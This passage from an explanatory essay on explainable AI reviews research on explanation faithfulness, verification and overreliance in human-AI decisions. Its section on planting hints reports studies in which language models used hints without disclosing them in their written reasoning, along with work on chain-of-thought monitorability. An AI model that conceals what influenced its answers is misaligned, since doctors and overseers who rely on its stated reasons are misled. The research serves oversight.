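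Different methods can also disagree about the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had met such conflicts in their work. One of the measures they used is the overlap between the top reasons:

agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If one method lists lactate, blood pressure and pulse, and another lists lactate, age and temperature, their agreement is 1/3. Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods frequently disagree, and that the people they studied often settled disagreements with rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

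Two explanations can disagree and both be true of the model. "No alert if lactate had been normal" and "no alert if blood pressure had been normal" give different reasons, but both are true of the hospital alert. Agreement between two methods doesn't show that their explanations are true, because the methods may share a bad assumption. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations to reduce the risk of a misleading one. That should help when the errors are random, as with LIME's sampling, but averaging a faithful heatmap with the output of an edge detector only produces a less faithful heatmap.

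When a removal test is used to choose between rival methods, the result depends on the value that replaces the removed input. If testers replace the patient's pulse with a normal one, the risk falls, and the SHAP chart that gives pulse 0.10 looks right. If they replace it with the fast pulse typical of a surgical ward, the risk stays the same, and the chart that gives pulse zero looks right. Each chart passes the test that uses its own baseline, so the hospital has to decide which comparison its doctors care about before it can say which chart is better.

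All these tests also work best when the supplier is honest, because a dishonest supplier can build models and explanations that show an auditor harmless reasons instead of the real ones.

### Planting a hint

The written reasons of a language model are harder to test by removal, since a sentence such as "the overall picture suggests infection" does not name an input that anyone could delete. Researchers get around this by adding an input whose effect they can measure. The hint test has four steps:

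1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those have written reasoning that mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026), which applies the test to 12 models with six types of hint, defines the result as a rate:

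faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers changed by the hint)

Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so a measure of how often they acknowledge a hint should count only the switches that the hint caused. Suppose each question has four options and, after the hint is added, 120 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to either of the other two. Chance alone seems to move about 20 answers to each option, so the hint probably caused only about 100 of the 120 switches. If 30 of the responses mention the hint, the rate is then 30% (30 of 100) instead of 25% (30 of 120).

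Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one set-up they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). In another they suggested a wrong answer. Both models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often followed these cues and wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

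Those models had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models with such training, using six types of hint and correcting for chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out a hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned one, so a doctor should not take a long, careful-looking argument as a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

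In Young's experiment, the rate of mentioning the hint was about 88% in the thinking and 33% in the answer. If mentions in the two places were unrelated, about 420 cases should have had words related to the hint in the answer alone, but only 48 did. The answers therefore seem to be an edited version of the thinking, with the hint usually left out. A hospital that stores only the answers would lose most of the evidence of the hint.

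Young counted keywords to get the 88%, while the Anthropic researchers counted reasoning only if it stated that the model had used the hint. A model that writes "the professor prefers B, but I should work it out myself" and then picks B would pass a keyword count without having stated that the hint influenced its answer. The 88% therefore does not show that models have become more than twice as candid since 2025.

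A hospital could run its own version of this test by deleting the consultant's "probably sepsis" from a set of old notes and seeing which of the AI's recommendations change. If the written reasons for those recommendations seldom mention the consultant, doctors should not treat the recommendations as an independent opinion. The test would not detect influences that nobody thought to delete.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examines two warning signs that models' written reasoning may become less informative. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning, because a model that can do this has less need to write out its real reasons. The second is how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text tend to do better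 without written reasoning, as do some newer designs, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, and Astra behaved better than Sol on other measures. Still, a hospital cannot assume that a model's chain of thought will be as informative in the next version as it was in the last.

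### Reading the model's internal activity

Because a model's written reasons may leave something out, an alternative is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents what it has read, and what it may write next, as long lists of numbers called activations. A natural language autoencoder translates these activations into text, then tries to rebuild them from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made both the translating component and the rebuilding component from copies of the model under study.

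Anthropic's plain-language account of the method gives the reason for this roundabout design. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly, but anyone can measure how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average over many activations. A description no more useful than the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. Reconstructions could score well on average and still miss a small part of an activation that matters a lot to one recommendation.

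In principle, the two copies could also score well by developing a private code in which "rabbit" stands for something else. The researchers discouraged this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the describer for drifting too far from normal language. They also ran a version of the removal test while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme. The description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to end the next with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The intervention worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The description had picked out something the model was using, but much remains unexplained because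 the intervention failed about half the time.

The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. They use the method mainly to find hypotheses to test in other ways. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The word "vodka" was a possible cue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They eventually found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

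Hospitals could use descriptions of a model's internal activity to check the reasons it writes. Suppose a model recommends intensive care and cites only pulse, blood pressure and lactate, but the descriptions repeatedly mention a consultant's opinion. An engineer could delete the consultant's note and run the case again. If the recommendation changes, the written reasons left out something important. If it does not, the model may have represented the opinion without relying on it. The check requires access to the model's activations, so a hospital that only sends text to a supplier's server will not be able to run it.

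Developers have become more interested in such methods as their doubts about written reasoning have grown. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to working on tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic already bases some working monitors on it, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

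### Whether to explain a black box at all

Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, "the explanation would equal the original model" (quoted in Hatherley and colleagues), and nobody would need the original. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* includes the same argument in its definitions, which describe the explanation of a black box as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

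This is partly right, as the hospital alert shows. If a hospital has found the one-line rule that fires for the same patients as the model, it can use the rule instead of the model, unless it also wants each patient's exact risk.

But Rudin's argument treats truth and completeness as the same thing, although *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* itself defines them separately. "No alert if this patient's lactate had been normal" is true of the model, and one extra run confirms it, but it contains far too little information to replace the model. So the argument shows that a post hoc explanation must leave something out if the model is too complex to read, but not that what remains must be false. The serious difficulty for the doctor is that the screen doesn't show whether the missing part matters. It would matter, for example, if the hour of the blood test were driving the alert.

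Rudin also makes a more practical argument, that if one explanation in ten is wrong and users cannot tell which, they cannot trust the explanations or the model behind them. This seems too strict, because doctors use many laboratory tests that are wrong more often than that. But doctors know the error rates of those tests and can order a second one, whereas explanations rarely come with an error rate. Errors in explanations may also be concentrated in unusual patients, for whom a small approximate model tends to fit badly and the recommendation itself is more likely to be wrong. Explanations that are right nine times in ten would be of little use if they usually failed in the cases the doctor needed to catch.

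She proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. She maintains that they are often just as accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend and that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A short rule list using only age, sex and number of past offences predicts rearrest about as well. This is strong evidence against assuming that a secret or complicated model must be better, although no model does very well on this task.

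Hatherley and colleagues reply that explanations do not have to reproduce a model's reasoning to be useful. Human experts often cannot report how they reached a judgement, yet people rely on their explanations. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. The comparison with science is weaker than it first appears, because engineers can use the ideal gas law safely only when someone has measured the pressures and temperatures at which it becomes inaccurate. Few hospitals have comparable measurements for a SHAP chart. The comparison with experts has a similar weakness, since a doctor who doubts a colleague's reasons can ask further questions and remember how the colleague's earlier advice turned out.

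Their better argument is that approximate explanations can help people predict what a model will do. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. In effect, those users were doing the removal test in their heads. How well this works depends on the model and the display. The SHAP chart for the hospital alert, for example, would wrongly lead a doctor to expect an alert even with normal blood pressure.

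Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists who had only the AI's output. This is good evidence against the claim that unfaithful or incomplete explanations are useless, but not against Rudin's recommendation, because neither group used an interpretable model. Hatherley and colleagues also accept that explanations may not reveal when a model relies on a spurious pattern, which limits their use for finding faults in the model.

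Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether an interpretable model of similar accuracy exists for the task. One may well exist for a ward alert based on a few dozen readings, and the hospital should ask the supplier to build one, such as a scorecard, and compare it with the black box on the same past patients. If the scorecard catches 89 of every 100 deteriorating patients and the black box catches 90, with equally many false alarms, the scorecard is probably the better choice, because nobody has to test whether its explanation is true. If the scorecard catches only 70, insisting on it would lead to deaths that an explanation is unlikely to prevent. Large gaps like this are more common with scans and free-text notes. A hospital that wants the more accurate model for those tasks will have to accept partial explanations, but it can at least require the supplier to report how the explanations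 performed on the removal and scrambling tests.

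## What makes an explanation useful to the person deciding

An explanation can pass the removal and scrambling tests and still not help the doctor. Suppose the screen correctly reports that lactate and blood pressure triggered the alert. The doctor now knows why the model raised it, but still needs to know whether the patient is about to deteriorate. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

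### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The operator has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI recommends answering "yes". Without an explanation, the operator can accept the answer, ignore it or solve the whole maze. If the AI also draws its path, the operator only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take very long but checking one is quick. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

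An AI that is often wrong can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly alone and gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let the person tell whether it is right. The person reaches 82% accuracy by accepting the AI's answer when it is right and working alone otherwise (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80). Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

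Even in a maze, the check has limits. A line that crosses a wall shows that the AI's path is bad, but there may be another path. The explanation also has to suit the question. Fok and Weld expect that an operator choosing the nearest of three exits would get little help from a path to the recommended exit, but would be helped by the shortest paths to all three. Highlighted text also works better for some questions than others. An operator can confirm Einstein's birthplace from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm. But a highlight on the enthusiastic opening of a film review is not enough to show that the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

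To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies in which people made decisions with AI explanations. They judge that the explanation let people verify the recommendation in five. The person and the AI together beat either alone in all five of those tests, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence score also did better than the person or the AI alone, so the explanation may have added nothing. Most of the 24 used feature attributions, for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend.

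The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were published. Four of the five successes also involved answering questions from text, so the type of task may have mattered as much as the explanation. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because when an AI is much more accurate than doctors, an explanation could prevent many of the doctors' mistakes without the pair beating the AI alone. The heatmaps that helped radiologists find lung lesions may have worked partly as a maze path does, by showing them a spot to inspect, although an unmarked lung may still contain a lesion.

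Some decisions can't be fully verified when they are made, because they depend on whether a patient will deteriorate or a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree, and an explanation can still help a doctor check part of the case, such as whether a high lactate reading is accurate and whether it has a harmless cause.

### Whether the explanation has to be true of the model

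Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to a single decision. If the maze AI had guessed "yes" and drawn a path afterwards, the path would misrepresent how the AI reached its answer, but the operator could check it just as well. The full list of weights in a large linear model is faithful but too long to check. Fok and Weld do think that faithful explanations can help people debug and audit a model, because developers and regulators want to know what it relies on and whether it will work on new cases. They add that such explanations may help operators learn over time what an AI is good at.

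This is convincing for the maze, where the operator can check the path without knowing anything about the AI, but less so for the ward. A doctor who remembers the patient's seizure has inferred that a fast pulse and high lactate misled the model, but has not verified that the patient will be well. That inference fails if the model relied on the hour of the blood test. One of Fok and Weld's own examples has the same weakness. They write that it should raise concern if an AI trained to classify lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung, but this is a reason for concern only if the model used the mark. An unfaithful explanation is therefore harmless when the operator can use it to prove the answer, but not when they use it to judge whether the model has made a mistake.

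Even faithful reasons don't reliably show whether a model is mistaken. A model can be wrong for a sensible reason, as with the film review, and nothing in the explanation will look odd. It can also be right for a bad reason, and the operator may then reject a correct answer. An operator who correctly spots a bad reason still has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

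### The cost of checking

An operator who could check a recommendation may still not do so. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. People weigh the time and effort of checking against what they stand to lose by accepting a wrong answer. An explanation reduces overreliance if it saves enough of that time and effort.

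Suppose an AI recommends sites for a safety inspector to visit. It is wrong in 15% of cases, and each wasted visit costs 100 minutes. The inspector can read a site's file first, which takes 20 minutes and catches 90% of the errors. An explanation that points to the relevant pages cuts the reading to 5 minutes. The average costs per recommendation, in minutes, are:

| What the inspector does | Checking | Errors that get through | Total |
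|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Checks without the explanation | 20 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Checks with the explanation | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Without the explanation, the inspector does better to accept everything, although this means an overreliance of 100%. With it, checking is worthwhile. In general, and ignoring any correct recommendations that the inspector wrongly rejects, checking pays when

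c < p × q × L

where c is the verification cost, p is the AI's error rate, q is the share of errors that checking catches and L is the cost of an error. Here the limit is 0.15 × 0.90 × 100, or 13.5 minutes.

Suppose the explanation is so well written that the inspector believes the AI is wrong only 5% of the time. The inspector then expects to lose 5 minutes by accepting everything and 5.5 by checking, so he or she stops checking. Accepting everything actually still loses 15 minutes, because the AI is as unreliable as before. The explanation has prevented no errors, even though checking now takes a quarter of the time.

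A persuasive explanation could also reduce the share of errors that checking catches. If it directs the inspector to pages that support the recommendation and the share falls from 90% to 30%, the total rises to 15.5 minutes (5 for checking and 10.5 for missed errors). The inspector would then be slightly worse off than if they accepted every recommendation without checking.

Fok and Weld draw a related distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and by its strategy. An inspector who accepts a wrong recommendation has overrelied by the usual measure, which looks at the outcome. But if checking would have taken more time than it saved, accepting was the right strategy. They prefer to judge the strategy, since operators can't know the outcome when they decide. The outcome measure still shows how many errors get through, which matters to the people those errors harm. If each wasted visit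 leaves a dangerous factory uninspected, the factory's workers might value an error at far more than 100 minutes.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. It also showed some groups its path, which went through a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong. The first study varied maze size and whether people saw the path. The second compared a path highlighted on the maze with one written as directions ("left, up, right"), and the third made the AI's mistakes more obvious. The fourth varied the bonus for a correct answer.

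| Study | Change | Maze | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlighted path added to the answer | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | Highlighted path added to the answer | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | Highlighted path added to the answer | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | Highlighted path instead of a written one | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | Highlighted path instead of a written one | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
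| 3 | Path that stops at the wall added to the answer | Hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| 4 | Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | Highlighted path added to the answer | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, where zero means no effect. A reduction of 1.74 would then take someone who accepts half of the AI's wrong answers down to about 15%. The path made no clear difference in easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance, but it helped in hard ones. Written paths were no better than no explanation. In the third study, 15 people saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer.

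The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanation. Participants chose repeatedly between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller sum for a maze that also showed the path, and the researchers adjusted the smaller sum until the two options seemed equally attractive. People gave up about 17 credits more for the path in a medium maze than in an easy one (95% interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one (10 to 28). The five studies had 731 participants in all, some of them counted in more than one study because the second and third reused groups from earlier ones.

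These results fit the account well, but the researchers chose a task that suited it. The wall is an unmistakable sign of error, and a SHAP chart has no equivalent. Vasconcelos and colleagues also report two earlier studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large. They suggest that the highlights saved little effort because people could easily skim even five paragraphs. That is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data. The maze studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier, but not how often this happens at work.

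### Why this and not that

Leaving out whatever does not bear on the operator's question makes an explanation quicker to check. A doctor who asks why an alert recommends intensive care probably wants to know why it does not recommend another night on the ward. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of research from philosophy and psychology, calls the actual outcome the fact and the expected alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If nearly everyone on the ward has a fast pulse, pulse does not explain why this patient should move and the others should stay. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than requests for every cause, because the answer only has to explain the difference.

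For an alert with two possible outcomes, a contrastive explanation is much the same as a counterfactual such as "no alert if lactate had been normal". With several possible diagnoses they differ, because a counterfactual changes the patient's data, while a contrastive explanation compares two diagnoses for the same data.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Most of them had advice from an AI that was right 71% of the time. Some saw only reasons for the AI's choice, while others saw how it compared with the exercise a layperson would probably have picked. Afterwards, without the AI, people who had seen the comparison chose correctly 47% of the time, against 39% for those who had seen only reasons for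 the AI's choice and 32% for those who had never had the AI. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was modest (0.35 standard deviations), and the comparison did not make people less accurate while they were using the AI.

This is good evidence that contrast helps people learn, which should eventually make them better at checking, but weaker evidence that it helps them catch errors. Whenever the AI was wrong, Buçinca and colleagues chose an alternative that was also wrong, so the comparison never included the correct answer. Doctors could face the same problem if an alert compared sepsis with pneumonia when the patient had a blood clot in the lung.

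The layout of an explanation also has to suit the task, but the layout people like best may not improve their decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 doctors diagnosed lung conditions with explanations laid out as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. Decision trees took the least mental effort and doctors trusted highlighted text the most, but layout had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy was above 95% even with the less reliable version of the AI, so no layout could have improved it much.

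### Evidence the operator can look up

A written explanation is easier to check when it cites something in front of the operator. For example, "The nurse recorded a seizure at 02:10" takes seconds to confirm in the notes.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how people use AI explanations at two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On each of the questions analysed here, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made a final choice. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Someone who always picked the right AI when either was correct would have scored only 78%, so the teams and AIs did better together than either could have alone. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong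 answers 12% more often.

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the explanations to find which predicted whether the AI was right and which predicted whether players chose its answer. Only grounding in evidence was among the top six for both. Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were among the best signs of a right answer, but players favoured explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. In one case, two AIs disagreed and the players correctly sided with the less confident one because its citation came from the question itself.

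The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways or have had easier questions. Players named an explanation as the reason for their choice in only 4.4% of decisions, compared with 55% for agreement between AIs. Explanations could have influenced players who didn't mention them, but the study offers only suggestive evidence of how much grounding contributes.

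Original documents and AI-written explanations can have different effects. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people either retrieved passages or explanations written by a language model to help them judge an AI's answers, and found that both made checking more efficient without making it less accurate overall. But with the written explanations, people became more likely to accept answers that the AI had synthesised. The researchers suggest that people may have been avoiding the effort of a difficult check, as the cost account would predict.

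*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a direct measure of whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Users in Wang and Yin's experiment became better at a different task, predicting the model's behaviour. Scores on the new measure improved only when outside information suited to the subject was added. Operators may therefore be no better able to check a language model's reasons if it merely rewrites them more clearly.

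### Known limits and uncertainty

An explanation can also show the operator which recommendations are most likely to be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who know that automatic exposure often fails in snow and override it there. Suppose the inspector learns that the AI is wrong for 55% of sites that have recently changed owners and for 5% of the rest, and that one site in five has recently changed owners. The overall error rate is still 15%. But the inspector can cut the average time lost from 15 minutes to 9.1 by reading the full file only for sites with new owners, without any explanation of individual recommendations.

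Confidence scores are meant to help in a similar way with each case, but operators need to know what the numbers mean. One quiz question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When players said they had chosen by confidence score, they were right only 52% of the time. Gor and colleagues recommend putting the scores of different AIs on a common scale.

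Words can also convey uncertainty. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." and proposes also explaining why the AI is uncertain, so that people notice possible inconsistencies in its verdict. Alternatively, the AI can list every answer it considers likely, so that a long list signals uncertainty. In earlier research that Kornowicz reviews, such lists made people more accurate at classifying images.

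### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that in some settings AI should stop giving recommendations. He describes one friend, Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then gives reasons, and another, Prudence, who asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it. When he asked an audience of more than 100 which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster. Miller thinks that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and that even contrastive explanations mainly persuade people, because they give reasons to prefer the recommendation to the alternatives.

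Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, lets the operator choose which options to examine. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion. The system narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor chooses to examine one, a common skin cancer called basal cell carcinoma. The screen lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

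Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half the houses. One group saw the AI's choice and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the choice, and a third saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without the choice. The rates for the last two groups therefore show how often people agreed or disagreed with a choice they never saw.

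| | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI's choice with evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the AI's choice, which was hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on every option | 53% | 24% |

The third group also had the best Brier score (the average squared difference between the probabilities people state and what happens) and took no longer than the others. But hiding the AI's choice seems to account for nearly all of the fall in overreliance, since the second group overrelied about as little. Showing evidence on every option did help people miss fewer correct answers than showing unlabelled evidence for only one.

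Whether this would improve decisions in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong 15% of the time, replacing its recommendation with evidence on every option would prevent about three wrong acceptances in 100 cases and add between five and six wrong rejections. The evidence can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

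In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against a conclusion. In his experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that someone earned more than the median income. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230 for people who could open the evidence, 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, but people who could open the evidence took about ten seconds longer per estimate than those with no help. Only 63% of them opened it in every round.

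The two experiments differ in several ways. For example, Kornowicz hid the evidence behind buttons, while Le and colleagues showed some of it from the start. Both used members of the public, and neither gave them evidence that could prove an answer, as a path through a maze can. Miller acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence, as they do explanations, and that weighing it will probably take more effort. He intends the approach for infrequent, serious decisions that leave time to explore the options, such as diagnosing a suspicious skin lesion. It would be much less suitable for a doctor answering alerts on a busy night shift.

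## What experiments show about decisions made with explanations

Some experiments use convenient tasks, such as mazes and house prices, but a hospital needs to know whether explanations improve decisions across many tasks and whether they help professionals. Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles found that, overall, people who had AI advice with explanations did much better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who had AI advice alone.

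### A small average effect

The experiments used different tasks, so Haag expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

effect = (mean score with explanations − mean score without) / standard deviation

Suppose doctors using the hospital alert make 80% of their decisions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.52 standard deviations would raise the average to 85.2%, and an effect of 0.09 would raise it to 80.9%.

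| AI with explanations, compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| AI alone, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| AI alone, similar past cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
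| AI alone, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Leaving out the studies at high risk of bias lowers the overall estimate of the benefit of adding explanations to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is compatible with no benefit. A study is at higher risk of bias if, for example, the researchers do not say how they assigned people to groups, or exclude some participants afterwards. Haag adds that an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), also found a small gain over AI alone that was not statistically significant.

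Of the three types of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases), only feature attributions have a significant effect, but the differences between the types could easily be due to chance. The types may still differ in effectiveness, because the intervals for the other two are wide enough to include both a useful benefit and some harm.

Most of the variation between studies comes from five of the 68 comparisons with AI alone. Without those five, the estimate is almost unchanged at 0.10, and the remaining results differ only slightly more than chance would predict. A small benefit therefore seems typical, with a few exceptions.

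Haag measured only the share of correct decisions, which can stay the same even when the kinds of mistakes change. If explanations made every alert more persuasive, for example, a doctor might accept more correct alerts but also more incorrect ones. Researchers can detect this change only by reporting acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with professionals. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory had 35 minutes to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Some workers, chosen at random,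 also saw a heatmap of where the AI suspected a defect.

A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time, because most boards were faultless. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Approving everything scores only 50% on this measure. Workers who saw only the AI's score reached 88.6%, and workers who also saw the heatmap reached 96.3%. The AI alone reached 95.6%, and nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps beat it. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board.

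In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, while the AI alone reached 82.2%. In Haag's units, the published figures imply effects of about 1.0 for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, both far above the average of 0.09.

Senoner and colleagues also reported how often people followed correct outputs and overruled wrong ones. Workers with only the score overruled 86.4% of the wrong outputs, for example, so their overreliance was 13.6%. Converting all the figures in this way gives:

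| | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists, score only | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 49.2% | 17.9% |

The workers rejected fewer correct outputs and accepted fewer wrong ones when they had heatmaps. The radiologists also rejected fewer correct outputs, but they accepted more wrong ones. Their average still improved because the AI was seldom wrong. Its published accuracy implies that it was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. In 100 X-rays with the same mix, heatmaps would cut the number of correct outputs that radiologists reject from about 25 to 16 and raise the number of wrong outputs they accept from 4.2 to 4.9, so total mistakes would fall from 29 to 21. Accepting a wrong output would have to do nearly 13 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one to cancel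 out this gain.

The rise in overreliance is uncertain because it is based on about five X-rays that the AI got wrong, and the paper's main text gives no significance test for it. It also did not lead to more missed lesions, since both groups found 90.4% of them. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. The balanced accuracy figures imply that radiologists with heatmaps reported a lesion on about 23% of the clear X-rays, compared with 32% for radiologists without them.

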